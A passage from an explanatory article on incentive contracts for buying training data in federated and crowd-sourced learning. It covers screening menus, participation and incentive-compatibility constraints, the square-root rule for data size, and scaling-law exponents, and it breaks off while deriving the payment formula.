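# Incentive contracts for data contribution in federated and crowd-sourced learning

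## What a data contribution contract is

A data contribution contract is an offer to pay someone a stated sum for letting a machine-learning model learn from a stated amount of their data. The party that trains the model, called the *server* here, normally offers several contracts at once. Each *user* (any person or organization with data to contribute, such as a hospital) accepts one or declines them all. Economists would call the server the principal and the user the agent.

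The server cannot see users' costs, so it publishes a list rather than a single price. A well-chosen list can do better than either a low or a high price per example. A low price loses users with high costs, while a high price attracts them but overpays everyone who would have accepted less.

### Models that travel, data that stay

Much of the work on these contracts concerns federated learning, which trains one model on data held by many owners. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had phones in mind, because people's photos and typed messages would make good training data but are too private or too large to copy into a data centre.

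So the model goes to the data. Training runs in rounds. In each round the server picks a random fraction of the devices and sends them the current model. Each device adjusts its copy by making a few passes over its own examples, then sends the adjusted copy back. The server averages the copies, giving each a weight in proportion to the number of examples behind it:

$$w_{\text{new}} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_k$$

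Here $w_k$ is the copy from device $k$, $n_k$ is the number of examples on that device and $n$ is the total. A device with 600 examples counts twice as much as one with 300. The next round starts from this average, and the raw examples never leave the devices.

The users can be small devices such as phones, or whole organisations. *A Comprehensive Survey of Incentive Mechanism for Federated Learning* (Zeng, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes cross-device training, which involves from a hundred to ten billion small machines, from cross-silo training, in which fewer than a hundred organisations, such as hospitals or banks, build a model together.

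In crowd-sourced learning, many outside people send a server examples or labels, such as photographs of street signs or judgements on whether a comment is abusive. The engineering differs a good deal from that of federated learning, but the server faces much the same problem in buying data, because each extra example burdens the person who supplies it and only that person knows how much.

### What a contribution costs

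McMahan and colleagues expected phones to take part only while charging and on unmetered wi-fi, when the owner would hardly notice. That is reasonable for a keyboard app that trains overnight, but less so for a sensor running on a battery or a hospital whose lawyers must approve every use of patient records. Kang, Xiong and colleagues (2019) objected in *Incentive Design for Efficient Federated Learning in Mobile Networks* that most earlier work assumed every invited device would join, although training uses computing power, energy and bandwidth.

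Contributing also puts privacy at risk, even when the raw data stay where they are. McMahan and colleagues pointed out that for a simple model that treats a text as a bag of words, the update can reveal exactly which words the user typed. Updates that sum over many examples in a large neural network are harder to read, though attacks on them exist. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, cautions in its *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* (2025) against assuming that the data exchanged in training, or the finished model, are anonymous.

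Ding, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivized Federated Learning and Unlearning*, show how to roll these burdens into one number. In the version of their model where nobody can withdraw data after training, one more example costs a user

$$c = \theta T + \xi\,\mathbb{E}[\ell]$$

A user's *marginal cost* is $c = \theta T + \xi\,\mathbb{E}[\ell]$, where $\theta$ is the training effort per round, $T$ is the number of rounds, and $\xi$ is the user's sensitivity about privacy. The expected training loss, $\mathbb{E}[\ell]$, measures how badly the shared model fits that user's data. A bad fit means the data are unusual, and unusual data reveal more about the user.

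In Ding and colleagues' simulation, five groups of users have training efforts of 1, 4, 6, 9 and 10. Once their privacy figures are included, the formula gives marginal costs of 3,300, 7,200, 6,200, 9,700 and 5,800, respectively. The group with the highest training effort has the second-lowest marginal cost because its members care less about privacy than most of the others. A server that judged users' costs by their hardware alone would therefore rank the groups incorrectly.

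Users with the same marginal cost form a *cost type*, and the types are numbered upwards from type 1, which has the lowest cost. Ding and colleagues assume that the server knows the number of users of each type from market research and past experience. Kang and colleagues assume only that it knows the probability that a given user belongs to each type. In both cases, the server doesn't know which type a particular user is. Asking doesn't help, because a user who expects more money for a higher cost has an incentive to exaggerate.

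Users also have a reason unrelated to price to contribute less. In *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents*, Procaccia, Shao and Shapira (2025) note that each update is a burden to its contributor but helps every participant, so users are tempted to leave the work to others. They prove that when users act without coordination, even the best stable outcome can impose an arbitrarily larger burden than cooperation would.

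### Choosing from a menu

Insurers faced a similar problem before federated learning existed, because customers know more about their own health than the company does. Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1976 that an insurer in this position gains by offering several policies and letting people sort themselves, which economists call *screening*. Econlib, an online economics library, gives the example of a policy with a low premium and a high deductible (the part of each bill that the customer pays). It appeals to healthy people, who expect few bills, and puts off the unhealthy. The insurer can therefore infer something about customers' health from the policies they choose, without asking for their medical histories.

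A *menu* for data works the same way, with cost in the place of health. Suppose there are two types. Type 1 can supply an example at a cost of 1 cent, type 2 at a cost of 2 cents. The server offers two options, 1,000 examples for $15 or 400 examples for $8. Each type's gain, after subtracting its cost, is:

| | 1,000 examples for $15 | 400 examples for $8 |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 (1 cent each) | $5 | $4 |
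| Type 2 (2 cents each) | −$5 | $0 |

Type 1 takes the large option, and type 2 takes the small one and breaks even. Economists assume that someone who breaks even will join, but the server can add a cent if that assumption is in doubt. A flat price of 2 cents per example would also attract both types, but the server would pay type 1 $20 for a thousand examples instead of $15.

The menu works because it passes two tests. Write $d_j$ for the data size in the option meant for type $j$, $r_j$ for the payment and $c_j$ for the type's marginal cost. The *participation constraint*, also called individual rationality, requires that each type do at least as well by joining as by staying out:

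$$r_j - c_j d_j \ge 0$$

The zero on the right is the payoff to a user who gets nothing by staying out. If the user has a better *outside option*, such as training a decent model alone, the value of that option replaces the zero.

*Incentive compatibility* requires that each type do best with the option meant for it, compared with every other option $m$ on the menu:

$$r_j - c_j d_j \ge r_m - c_j d_m$$

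Both sides contain the same $c_j$ because a type 1 user who takes the type 2 option still supplies each example at a cost of 1 cent. Suppose the server paid each type exactly its cost, $10 for 1,000 examples and $8 for 400. Both types would be willing to join, but type 1 users would gain nothing from the large option and $4 from the small one, so every user would choose the small option and supply only 400 examples. To get 1,000 examples from type 1 users, the server must pay them more than their cost. Economists call the excess an *information rent*. The size of the rent and the payments are calculated with the payment rule.

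Keeping the expensive type's option small also helps. If the server asked type 2 for 1,000 examples as well, it would have to pay at least $20, and type 1 could take that offer and keep $10 as profit. Regulators face the same problem when they negotiate with polluting firms. *The Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences in Memory of Alfred Nobel* (2007) gives the general rule that firms claiming high costs of cutting emissions must be held to a low level of activity, or every firm will make the same claim.

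### Why one option per type is enough

Instead of offering a menu, the server could run an auction, negotiate with each user, or send out a questionnaire and pay according to the answers. Could any of these get the server a better deal?

A result called the revelation principle rules that out. Under any scheme, however elaborate, each type ends up with some data size and some payment when every user plays as well as they can. If the server instead publishes these pairs as a menu, a type 1 user will not prefer type 2's pair, because that user could have got it in the original scheme by behaving like a type 2 user, and would already have done so. Each type is therefore content with its own pair, and the menu gives the same result as the original scheme. So the server loses nothing by considering only menus that have one option per type and satisfy incentive compatibility.

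According to the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2007), Leonid Hurwicz introduced incentive compatibility in 1972, Allan Gibbard formulated the first version of the revelation principle in 1973, and several economists, including Roger Myerson and Eric Maskin, extended it at the end of that decade. According to the same account, a scheme can have several stable outcomes, and the principle guarantees only that the good one is among them. This does no harm in the simple menu, because a user's gain depends only on his or her own choice, but it matters when users affect one another's costs or rewards.

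The argument also requires the server to commit to the payments it offers. Once a user picks the large option, the server knows that this user has low costs and has an incentive to reduce the payment. If users expect this, low-cost users will choose the options meant for high-cost users, and the sorting fails.

The designer chooses the number of types, since real costs do not fall into neat groups. Kang and colleagues used ten types in their main simulation and found that the server's profit rose with the number of types. More types also mean more conditions to check. With $J$ types there are $J$ participation constraints and $J(J-1)$ comparisons between options, or $J^2$ conditions in all, so ten types require 100.

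### From publication to payment

Under the contract, the server publishes the menu, users choose from it, training runs, and the server pays them. Each side's knowledge changes during this process. The table follows Ding and colleagues' account, simplified to the case where no user leaves.

| Step | The server knows | A user knows |
|---|---|---|
| The server publishes the menu | How many users of each type exist, but not who they are | His or her own type |
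| Users choose | Each user's type, from the option chosen | His or her own type, but not the others' |
| Training runs | How much each user's updates improve the model | How well the model fits his or her data |
| The server pays | Which users returned their updates | What he or she really did |

Users also lack some information. Before training, they cannot tell how unusual their data will be, so they can only estimate the privacy part of their cost. Ding and colleagues let them use the average.

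The menu does not solve the difficulty in the last row. A user's cost exists before anyone signs, and economists call the problem it causes adverse selection. The user decides how much work to do after signing, and the problem this causes is called moral hazard. Someone who agrees to train on 1,000 examples might use 200. A user might also do no training and send back the model unchanged or with a little noise added. *Incentive-Based Federated Learning* (Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya, 2025) lists both tricks and notes that the server has trouble detecting them. Incentive compatibility makes it worthwhile for users to choose the right option, but it gives them no reason to do the work that option requires.

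Much of the literature sets aside the problem of checking that users contribute what they agreed to. Ding and colleagues assume that users who accept an option train on the agreed amount of data, which is partly why the server can know so much by the end. Kang and colleagues have the server withhold payment from users who misbehave and blacklist them. This deters misbehavior only if the server can detect it, and in federated learning the server never sees the data.

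### How the idea reached federated learning

By 2019 economists had spent decades studying contracts for hidden costs, especially in public procurement, where a government buys from contractors without knowing what the work costs them. Kang and colleagues brought this kind of contract to federated learning in an early and much-cited design. Unlike in the menu above, the hidden type is the quality of a user's data, and each option pairs a payment with a computing speed instead of a data size. Training on better data takes fewer passes, so a user with good data can offer the same speed using less energy. The two constraints work the same way here.

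Kang and colleagues tested the design in a simulation with 100 data owners and MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The accuracy of the owners' data ranged from 20% to 92%. For the four types they plotted, each owner gained most from the option meant for that type, and none lost by joining. This confirms little beyond the algebra, because the simulated owners were built to maximise their gain, and it doesn't test whether real people would choose as carefully. The server also earned more than under a Stackelberg game, in which it announces a reward and owners then decide how much to contribute. They explain that a short list of options gives owners less room to increase their own gain, so more of it goes to the server.

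Contracts soon began to cover data size. The 2021 survey by Zeng and colleagues describes a contract that covers both data size and communication time. *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning* (2022) then shifted the aim from eliciting users' private types to maximizing the data each user contributes.

Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya describe contract theory as the most common approach when a central server runs the training. They see it as a natural fit, with the server as employer and the users as employees, but object that most of these contracts benefit the server rather than everyone. The objection is fair, because the server chooses the contract options that suit it best, and the participation constraint only ensures that users will not lose by joining.

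## Weigh the value of more data against its cost

A server needs to decide how much data to buy from each user before it can set payments. Each extra example from a user improves the model less than the one before, while the price per example stays the same, so at some point the next example is no longer worth buying. If the server could see each user's marginal cost and paid exactly that, it would stop when the value of the next example fell to that cost. Real servers can't see these costs, so they have to plan with a higher figure, the virtual cost, which includes the extra payment, or rent, that they give up to users with lower costs.

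### Why one user's noise costs a/d

In each training round, a user computes an update to make the model fit their data better. A different sample of the user's data would have given a slightly different update, so every update contains some random error. If the user averages over $d$ independent examples, the variance of that error is $\sigma^2/d$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance from a single example, so doubling the number of examples halves the variance.

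The server then averages the updates. In the objective that Ding and colleagues use, all $I$ users count equally, however much data each of them trains on. The variance of the average is then

$$\frac{1}{I^2}\sum_{i=1}^{I}\frac{\sigma^2}{d_i}$$

Each user has a separate term in this sum, so one user's data cannot make up for another's. Suppose two users supply 1,000 examples between them. If each supplies 500, their values of $1/d$ add up to 0.004. If one supplies 950 and the other 50, the sum is 0.021, about five times as large, because the server gives the noisy update from 50 examples the same weight as the better one from 950.

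Ding and colleagues prove that this noise carries through to the finished model. For a training method called Scaffold, a relative of the federated averaging that McMahan and colleagues introduced, the expected squared distance between the model's parameters and the best possible ones after $t$ rounds is at most

$$\frac{1}{t+1}\left(\frac{b\,\sigma^2}{I}\sum_{i=1}^{I}\frac{1}{s_i} + \lVert w_0 - w^*\rVert^2\right)$$

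Here $s_i$ is the number of examples user $i$ processes in one step, $b$ is a constant that depends on the step size, $w_0$ is the starting model and $w^*$ is the best model. Ding and colleagues keep $s_i$ proportional to $d_i$, so $1/d_i$ can stand in for $1/s_i$. The last term depends only on the starting model, so buying data doesn't change it. This leaves a loss of $a/d$ for each user. The *value weight* $a$ combines the constants and converts noise into money. It is higher when accuracy is worth more to the server.

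The proof assumes each user's loss is bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, which isn't true of neural networks. It also gives an upper limit on the error, which Ding and colleagues treat as if it were the loss itself. For plain federated averaging, the limit also includes a term for how much users' data differ, which no amount of data removes.

Wu, Ye and colleagues (2021), in *Incentivizing Differentially Private Federated Learning*, arrived at $a/d$ in a different way, partly by experiment. Their users add random noise to their updates to achieve differential privacy, which limits how much anyone can learn from the updates about a single example. The noise variance needed for a given level of protection is proportional to $1/d$, so users with more data need less noise. The researchers trained a digit classifier on MNIST at several noise levels and fitted its test accuracy as 0.9351 minus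 a constant times the variance. Accuracy therefore falls short of its ceiling by an amount of the form $a/d$.

All this depends on the server weighting every update equally. If it weighted each update by the number of examples behind it, as McMahan and colleagues did, the variance would be $\sigma^2/D$, where $D$ is the total number of examples from all users. The variance would then not depend on who supplied the data, so the server would need a different contract.

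As $d$ approaches zero, the $a/d$ loss grows without limit, so a server that follows this formula will buy from every user, however expensive. A real server could leave someone out, which removes that user's noise but makes the model fit that kind of data less well. In *JSAM*, Xu, Zhang and Huang (2026) let the server decide how often to select each user, and prove that it should favour users who care little about privacy and may exclude the most sensitive ones altogether. The $a/d$ loss best suits a server that has already decided whose data the model must serve, such as a hospital network that wants every member represented.

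### The square-root rule

A user with marginal cost $c$ who supplies $d$ examples burdens the server with the noise that remains and the payment:

$$\frac{a}{d} + c\,d$$

One more example reduces the noise loss by about $a/d^2$ and adds $c$ to the payment. The server should keep buying until the two are equal:

$$\frac{a}{d^2} = c \quad\Rightarrow\quad d = \sqrt{\frac{a}{c}}$$

At this size the noise loss and the payment both equal $\sqrt{ac}$, so the total is $2\sqrt{ac}$. With $a = 10{,}000$ and three cost types, the server gets the following (sizes rounded to whole examples):

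| Marginal cost $c$ | Data size $d$ | Noise loss $a/d$ | Payment $c\,d$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 2 | 71 | 141 | 141 | 283 |
| 4 | 50 | 200 | 200 | 400 |

The server asks for half as many examples from a user whose cost per example is four times as high, and pays that user twice as much in total. It doesn't cut back further because the first examples from any user are so valuable. This works only while the server knows each user's cost. If it published these three options as a menu, a user with a cost of 1 per example would choose 50 examples for 200 and make a profit of 150.

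The parameters in Ding and colleagues' simulation amount to a value weight of 100 million in units of payment. If the server could see the five marginal costs given earlier, which run from 3,300 to 9,700, the same rule would lead it to ask for 174 examples at the lowest cost and 102 at the highest. The costs differ by a factor of almost three, and the data sizes by a factor of 1.7.

Moderate mistakes in the data size add little to the server's total. If the server buys $k$ times the ideal amount, its total rises by a factor of $(k + 1/k)/2$. Buying 50% too much adds 8%, and buying twice the ideal amount adds 25%. A server that misjudges a user's cost by a factor of two gets the size wrong by a factor of 1.4, which adds only 6%. This tolerance helps because real servers have poor cost figures.

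In *Buying Data of Unknown Quality*, Hu, Wainwright and Bates (2026) derive the same rule for a buyer who wants to estimate some quantity from purchased samples. They split the value weight into $\beta$, how much the buyer cares about accuracy, and $V$, how noisy a single sample is. With $n$ samples at price $p$ each, the loss is $\beta V/n + p\,n$. It is smallest at $n = \sqrt{\beta V/p}$, where it equals $2\sqrt{\beta p V}$.

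The total depends on price and variance only through their product, $pV$, the price of a unit of information. Samples that cost 1 and have a variance of 4 are therefore as good a deal as samples that cost 4 and have a variance of 1, although the buyer would take four times as many of the first. Hu and colleagues rank sellers in an auction by this product.

### The same rule in survey sampling

Statisticians worked this out for surveys long before anyone trained models on phones. A pollster who wants a national total divides the population into groups, called strata, and interviews some people in each. If stratum $h$ has $N_h$ people, their answers have a standard deviation of $S_h$, and the pollster interviews $n_h$ of them, the variance of the estimate is close to

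$$\sum_h \frac{N_h^2 S_h^2}{n_h}$$

when the samples are small compared with the strata. This is a sum of $a/d$ terms with $a = N_h^2 S_h^2$. In 1934 Jerzy Neyman showed how to divide a fixed number of interviews so that the variance is as small as possible: each stratum's share should be proportional to $N_h S_h$. Neyman's solution, as *Optimum Allocation for Adaptive Multi-Wave Sampling in R* (2021) presents it, assumes that an interview costs the same everywhere. With unequal costs the rule becomes

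$$n_h \propto \frac{N_h S_h}{\sqrt{c_h}}$$

and the square root of the cost is back. If interviews in a remote region cost four times as much as in a city of the same size, and opinions vary equally in both, the pollster should do half as many there.

The same problem arises in databases when someone samples rows from a huge table to get a quick approximate answer, and some parts of the table are slower to sample than others. *Index-Assisted Stratified Sampling for Online Aggregation* (2026) gives a "modified Neyman allocation" for this case. It aims to reach a fixed precision at the lowest cost, but the sample sizes again vary with each part's standard deviation divided by the square root of its sampling cost. Rounding them to whole rows makes a negligible difference.

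Value weights also enter through a square root. Suppose that costs are equal and the server can afford $B$ examples in all. A derivation in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), which concerns human checks on the output of AI systems, gives

$$n_j = \frac{B\sqrt{a_j}}{\sum_k \sqrt{a_k}}$$

A buyer who wants 800 examples from three users with value weights of 1, 4 and 25 should buy 100, 200 and 500 from them, respectively. The third user has 25 times the weight of the first but supplies five times the data. If costs also differ, a user with four times the weight and four times the cost per example should supply the same amount as the baseline user.

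The weights depend partly on which of two aims the designer chooses, and the same derivation compares them. Seeking a guarantee that holds however the answers vary within a group leads to weights of $\pi_j^2$, where $\pi_j$ is the group's share of the whole, so each group supplies data in proportion to its size. Seeking the lowest variance leads to weights of $\pi_j^2 S_j^2$, so groups whose answers vary more supply more. Lower variance is the better aim when groups differ a lot, but someone first has to estimate how much each group's answers vary.

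A server that runs federated training can reason in the same way. If it gives user $k$'s update weight $w_k$ in the average, and a single example from that user has variance $\sigma_k^2$, then the user's value weight $a_k$ is proportional to $w_k^2\sigma_k^2$. A hospital whose update gets double the weight in the average has four times the value weight and should supply twice the data.

### Losses that fall more slowly

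Random noise averages out at the rate $1/n$, but a model's loss also falls because it learns rarer and subtler patterns, and that often happens more slowly. Suppose the part of the loss that data can remove is $A\,n^{-\rho}$, where $n$ is the number of examples and the exponent $\rho$ is how quickly more data help. Hu and colleagues allow any $\rho$ above 0 and up to 1, and $\rho = 1$ gives back the case above. Minimising $A\,n^{-\rho} + c\,n$ gives

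$$n = \left(\frac{\rho A}{c}\right)^{1/(1+\rho)}$$

When the marginal cost quadruples, the best data size falls to 0.50 of its former level if $\rho = 1$, to 0.40 if $\rho = 1/2$ and to 0.28 if $\rho = 0.1$. At the best size, the payment always equals $\rho$ times the remaining removable loss, so if $\rho$ is small the server should stop while plenty of that loss is left. A small $\rho$ also means that the payment changes little with cost. When the marginal cost quadruples, the payment rises by only 13% if $\rho = 0.1$, but doubles if $\rho = 1$.

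The exponent depends on how one measures the loss. The root-mean-square error in a noisy problem falls with exponent 1/2, according to *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026), a work on models of the forces between atoms. The square of that error falls with exponent 1, so a designer who takes an exponent from someone else's graph needs to check which error it shows. The same work treats exponents well below 1/2 as a sign that part of the problem remains unresolved and that a better model, optimizer or dataset would help.

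Learning theory guarantees that, whatever the data look like, the excess error in classification shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-1/2}$, up to a constant that depends on how flexible the model is (*Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, 2026). Much faster curves, even exponential ones, require strong conditions, such as a clear gap between the classes. An exponent of 1/2 is a sensible default for a server that knows little about its problem.

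### What the exponents are in practice

Several recent papers fit the exponent to data. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) refitted the training runs behind Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind study of how language models improve with size and data, and trained their own small language models on educational web text. Other papers fit the exponent for programming code (*Scaling Laws for Code*, 2025), measurements of single cells (*Scaling an Autoregressive Transformer for Single-Cell Generation*, 2026), and satellite and aerial images (*Scaling Remote Sensing Foundation Models*, 2025). *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) does so for small language models trained on simple stories and on Wikipedia text.

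Most organizations that buy data have spreadsheets, not web-scale text. For them, the most useful evidence comes from *Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data* (Kaihua Ding, 2026; the contract model above is by Ningning Ding and others). A class of 127 graduate students followed one protocol on 18 public datasets, such as credit defaults and house prices, and produced 1,648 learning curves.

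| Models and data | Source | Exponent $\rho$ | Data left when cost quadruples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear models, tables | Kaihua Ding | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| Single-cell models | *Scaling an Autoregressive Transformer for Single-Cell Generation* | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Small language models, web text | Barkeshli and colleagues | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| Boosted trees, tables | Kaihua Ding | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Chinchilla runs, refitted | Barkeshli and colleagues | 0.41 | 0.37 |
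| Random forests, tables | Kaihua Ding | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Code models | *Scaling Laws for Code* | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Small language models, stories and Wikipedia | *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.29 to 0.31 |
| Satellite and aerial images | *Scaling Remote Sensing Foundation Models* | 0.03 | 0.26 |

None of these exponents reaches 1, and neural networks fall short of it even on a very simple task. Barkeshli and colleagues trained networks to predict random walks, where each step depends only on the current position. Counting how often each step occurs would give a loss that falls as $1/n$. The networks' exponent was about 0.75 on a random graph and about 0.55 when the walk followed the frequencies of word pairs in English.

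These exponents are less precise than they look. Every loss has a floor that more data cannot remove, and Barkeshli and colleagues show that a fit that omits it can understate the exponent by more than a factor of two. The 0.03 for satellite and aerial images may well be too low, because it comes from a nearly straight line on a logarithmic plot of the loss, fitted without some failed runs. The original fit to the Chinchilla runs gave 0.28, which *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) still uses, but the refit gives values between 0.3 and 0.6 depending on model size. Kaihua Ding found that students who followed the same instructions with the same random seed got exponents that differed by about 14%, because they prepared the data differently.

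An error floor does not change the best data size, because a constant drops out of the calculation, but it can make buying data pointless. Kaihua Ding calculated how many rows a model needs to reach an error of 0.15, where random guessing gives 0.5. Boosted trees need about 200 rows on a census dataset and about 16,500 on a dataset about telecom customer cancellations. On several other datasets the floor is above 0.15, so no number of rows is enough. Ding concludes that for tabular data the floor matters more than the exponent.

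The square root is still a fair approximation for types with similar costs. Suppose the true exponent is 0.4 and the server has found the right size for its cheapest type. For a type that costs four times as much, the square-root rule gives half that size, when the best is 0.37 of it. This raises the total of payment and removable loss by only 2%. If costs differ by a factor of a hundred, the rule gives almost three times the best size, and the total is about 25% too high. So the square root will do for a group of similar phones, but a menu that covers both phones and hospitals needs the general formula.

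To get that first size right, the server also needs a learning curve measured near the amounts it expects to buy. These exponents describe models trained on one pool of data, and a federated server that weights users equally has a different curve. It can measure that curve by varying how much data each user trains on, much as Wu and colleagues varied the noise.

### What one more example costs a user

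On the other side of the trade-off is $c$. Wu and colleagues build it from three parts, computing, communication and privacy:

$$c = c_{\text{computing}} - c_{\text{radio}} + c_{\text{privacy}}$$

The computing part is the energy the chip uses to train on one more example, over all passes and rounds. It grows with the square of the chip's clock speed, so a phone that runs faster finishes sooner but uses more energy for the same work. The privacy part is the money a user expects to lose per example if the data leak, scaled by how weak the privacy protection is.

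The radio part has a minus sign because Wu and colleagues assume that each round has a fixed length and that a phone spends whatever time is left after training on a slow upload. More training then means less time with the radio on. In their simulations, the most efficient chips draw between 0.13 and 0.20 watts while training and the radio draws 0.2 watts, so for these phones an extra example saves energy, and only the privacy part makes it a burden. An update takes the same number of bits to send however many examples a phone trained on, so a designer whose phones upload as fast as they can and then switch the radio off should leave the radio part out.

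Some of the communication cost doesn't depend on data size. These fixed costs don't affect the best size, since they drop out of the calculation as the floor does, but the payment must cover them or the user won't join.

Adding up the three parts of a user's cost greatly simplifies the contract. If each part had four possible levels, treating them separately would give 64 kinds of user and 4,096 participation and incentive conditions to check. But users compare options only by payment and total cost, so someone with an inefficient chip and few privacy worries will make the same choice as someone with an efficient chip and more worries if their totals are equal. Wu and colleagues therefore rank users by the sum, as Ding and colleagues do.

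This works when costs rise linearly, but privacy costs may not. Xu and colleagues base a user's privacy cost on the privacy budget, which caps how much the updates may reveal about any one example, rather than on the number of examples. The cost is the user's sensitivity multiplied by the budget. Each training round reveals a little more, so the cost also rises with the number of rounds the server selects the user for. The researchers found that the least sensitive users can have the highest total privacy cost because the server selects them so often.

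Saputra, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Federated Learning Framework with Straggling Mitigation and Privacy-Awareness*, consider phones that upload part of their data in encrypted form. In their model, the privacy cost grows with the logarithm of the amount uploaded, so each further example adds less cost than the last. For large amounts, the server minimises roughly $a/d + \kappa \ln d$, where $\kappa$ is the scale of the privacy cost, and the best size is $d = a/\kappa$. Someone with four times the privacy cost should therefore supply a quarter of the data, instead of half as under a linear cost.

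It is hard to know which shape is right. A logarithmic cost is plausible for someone who has already revealed a lot and feels there is little left to hide, but less plausible for medical images of different patients, where each image exposes a new person.

### Evidence on what people ask for

Few studies measure how much people want to be paid for their data, and none discussed here gives the price of one more example. *Data marketplaces can increase the willingness to share social media data* (2025) reports an experiment with data from X, formerly Twitter. Participants were more willing to sell their data than to donate them, even for between $0.25 and $2. The experiment used incentives to encourage honest answers, but it did not take place in a real marketplace, and the researchers say that one is needed to confirm the result. The price is for a person's data as a whole. There is no reason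 to think that people value their posts one by one, so dividing the price by the number of posts would not give a reliable price per example.

The experiment in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) points to higher privacy costs than earlier studies, which found that people would pay little for protection. Participants could bid for a label that guaranteed their data would not leak. The average bid was close to the theoretical optimum, and people who chose personalised AI services bid more than theory predicted, although their choice suggested that they cared less about privacy. The researchers suggest that people value a guarantee more than the uncertain promises of real privacy labels. What people pay to prevent a leak is also a different quantity from what they would accept to risk one. Still, the result suggests that servers could underestimate privacy costs if they infer them from behaviour,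 because someone who happily uses a personalised service may have a high privacy cost.

Contract papers mostly avoid the problem by choosing the numbers themselves. Ding and colleagues pick the training efforts and privacy figures of their five groups, and they multiply the privacy figures by eight for users who cannot withdraw their data later. They also weight payments by $10^{-10}$ to bring money and accuracy onto comparable scales, and that weight strongly affects how much data the server buys. Wu and colleagues draw clock speeds, chip efficiencies and a privacy loss of between 0.010 and 0.016 per example at random from short lists. They set the price of energy at 0.5 and the value of accuracy at 500. A data sheet could supply the hardware figures but not the privacy loss or the value of accuracy, so a simulation that uses them shows how a contract behaves for those numbers, not how much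 money it would save.

To estimate users' costs better, a server can offer randomly chosen users different payments for the same small task and see how many accept. The share that accepts at each price shows the distribution of costs, which is all that a menu of contracts requires. The figures for data sizes can be rough, because errors there do little harm. Payments need more care, because a user will turn down the offer if the server has underestimated their costs even slightly.

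## Set payments that make every user type join

Once the server has chosen a data size for each cost type, it needs the smallest payments that will make every user join and pick the option meant for their type. For example, if three types have marginal costs of 1, 2 and 4 cents per example and the server wants 100, 58 and 35 examples from them, the smallest payments are 228, 186 and 140 cents. These data sizes are the best ones for a value weight of 10,000 when the types are equally common and only users know their costs.

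### From nine conditions to three

Three types mean three participation constraints and six comparisons between options. Ding and colleagues prove that a menu satisfies all nine exactly when it satisfies three simpler conditions, and the same holds for any number of types:

1. The costliest type at least breaks even.
2. Data sizes and payments never rise as cost rises.
3. The pay gap between two neighbouring options is large enough to cover the extra examples at the cheaper type's cost, but no larger than their cost to the costlier type.

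In symbols, the third condition is

$$c_j(d_j - d_{j+1}) \;\le\; r_j - r_{j+1} \;\le\; c_{j+1}(d_j - d_{j+1})$$

Type 1's option requires 42 more examples than type 2's. The extra examples cost type 1 users 42 cents and type 2 users 84 cents, so the larger option must pay between 42 and 84 cents more. If the difference is below 42 cents, type 1 users will take the smaller option, and if it is above 84 cents, type 2 users will take the larger one.

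Francetich and Schipper (2025), in *Screening with Discrete Types and Discrete Contracts*, prove the reduction in plain algebra. The first step shows that sizes must fall as costs rise. Let type $j$ be cheaper than type $k$. Neither may prefer the other's option:

$$r_j - c_j d_j \ge r_k - c_j d_k \qquad\text{and}\qquad r_k - c_k d_k \ge r_j - c_k d_j$$

Adding the two cancels the payments and leaves

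$$(c_k - c_j)(d_j - d_k) \ge 0$$

Since $c_k$ is larger than $c_j$, $d_j$ can't be smaller than $d_k$. The left-hand comparison then gives $r_j - r_k \ge c_j(d_j - d_k) \ge 0$, so the larger size also comes with the larger payment.

The server can't get users with higher costs to supply more data than users with lower costs, however much it values each type's data. Suppose type 3 users have higher costs than type 2 users but hold rare data, so the server wants 35 examples from each type 3 user and only 30 from each type 2 user. Type 2 users will choose the 30-example option only if it pays at most 10 cents less than the 35-example option. But type 3 users will also choose the 30-example option unless it pays at least 20 cents less. No payments can meet both conditions. Laffont and Martimort (2001) call this clash non-responsiveness in *The Theory of Incentives I*. The server's best response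 is to offer both types the same option.

The second step removes all but one participation constraint. Write $J$ for the costliest type. For any other type $j$,

$$r_j - c_j d_j \;\ge\; r_J - c_j d_J \;\ge\; r_J - c_J d_J \;\ge\; 0$$

The first inequality holds because type $j$ doesn't prefer type $J$'s option, the second because type $j$ can do the same work at a lower cost, and the third because type $J$ breaks even. So if the users with the highest costs are willing to join, all the other users are too.

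The third step shows that it is enough to compare neighbours. Suppose type 1 doesn't prefer type 2's option and type 2 doesn't prefer type 3's. The second of these means that

$$r_2 - r_3 \ge c_2(d_2 - d_3) \ge c_1(d_2 - d_3)$$

because $c_2$ is larger than $c_1$ and $d_2$ is at least $d_3$. Type 1 users therefore do at least as well with option 2 as with option 3, and at least as well with their own option as with option 2, so they have no reason to jump to option 3. Repeating the argument covers any number of types. It also works in the other direction: if type 2 users think the extra pay for option 1 isn't worth the work, type 3 users, who find the work costlier, will think so too.

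This last step relies on user types having the same ranking by the cost of an extra example at every data size. With logarithmic privacy costs, for instance, an extra example might cost one user more than another at small sizes but less at large ones. Laffont and Martimort warn that if the ranking changes, the server must consider every combination of constraints and will quickly need numerical methods.

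The ranking also fails if the server buys two kinds of data, such as scans and blood tests, and each user has a separate cost for each. In Laffont and Martimort's two-task case, comparing neighbours is still enough if the two costs are only weakly correlated. If they are strongly correlated, so that most users have either low costs for both tasks or high costs for both, the server must also stop users with low costs for both from taking the option meant for those with high costs for both.

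### The payment formula

The third condition sets a floor under each payment that depends only on the payment one step down. The server can therefore start with the costliest type and work upwards, paying the minimum each time:

$$r_3 = c_3 d_3 = 4 \times 35 = 140$$

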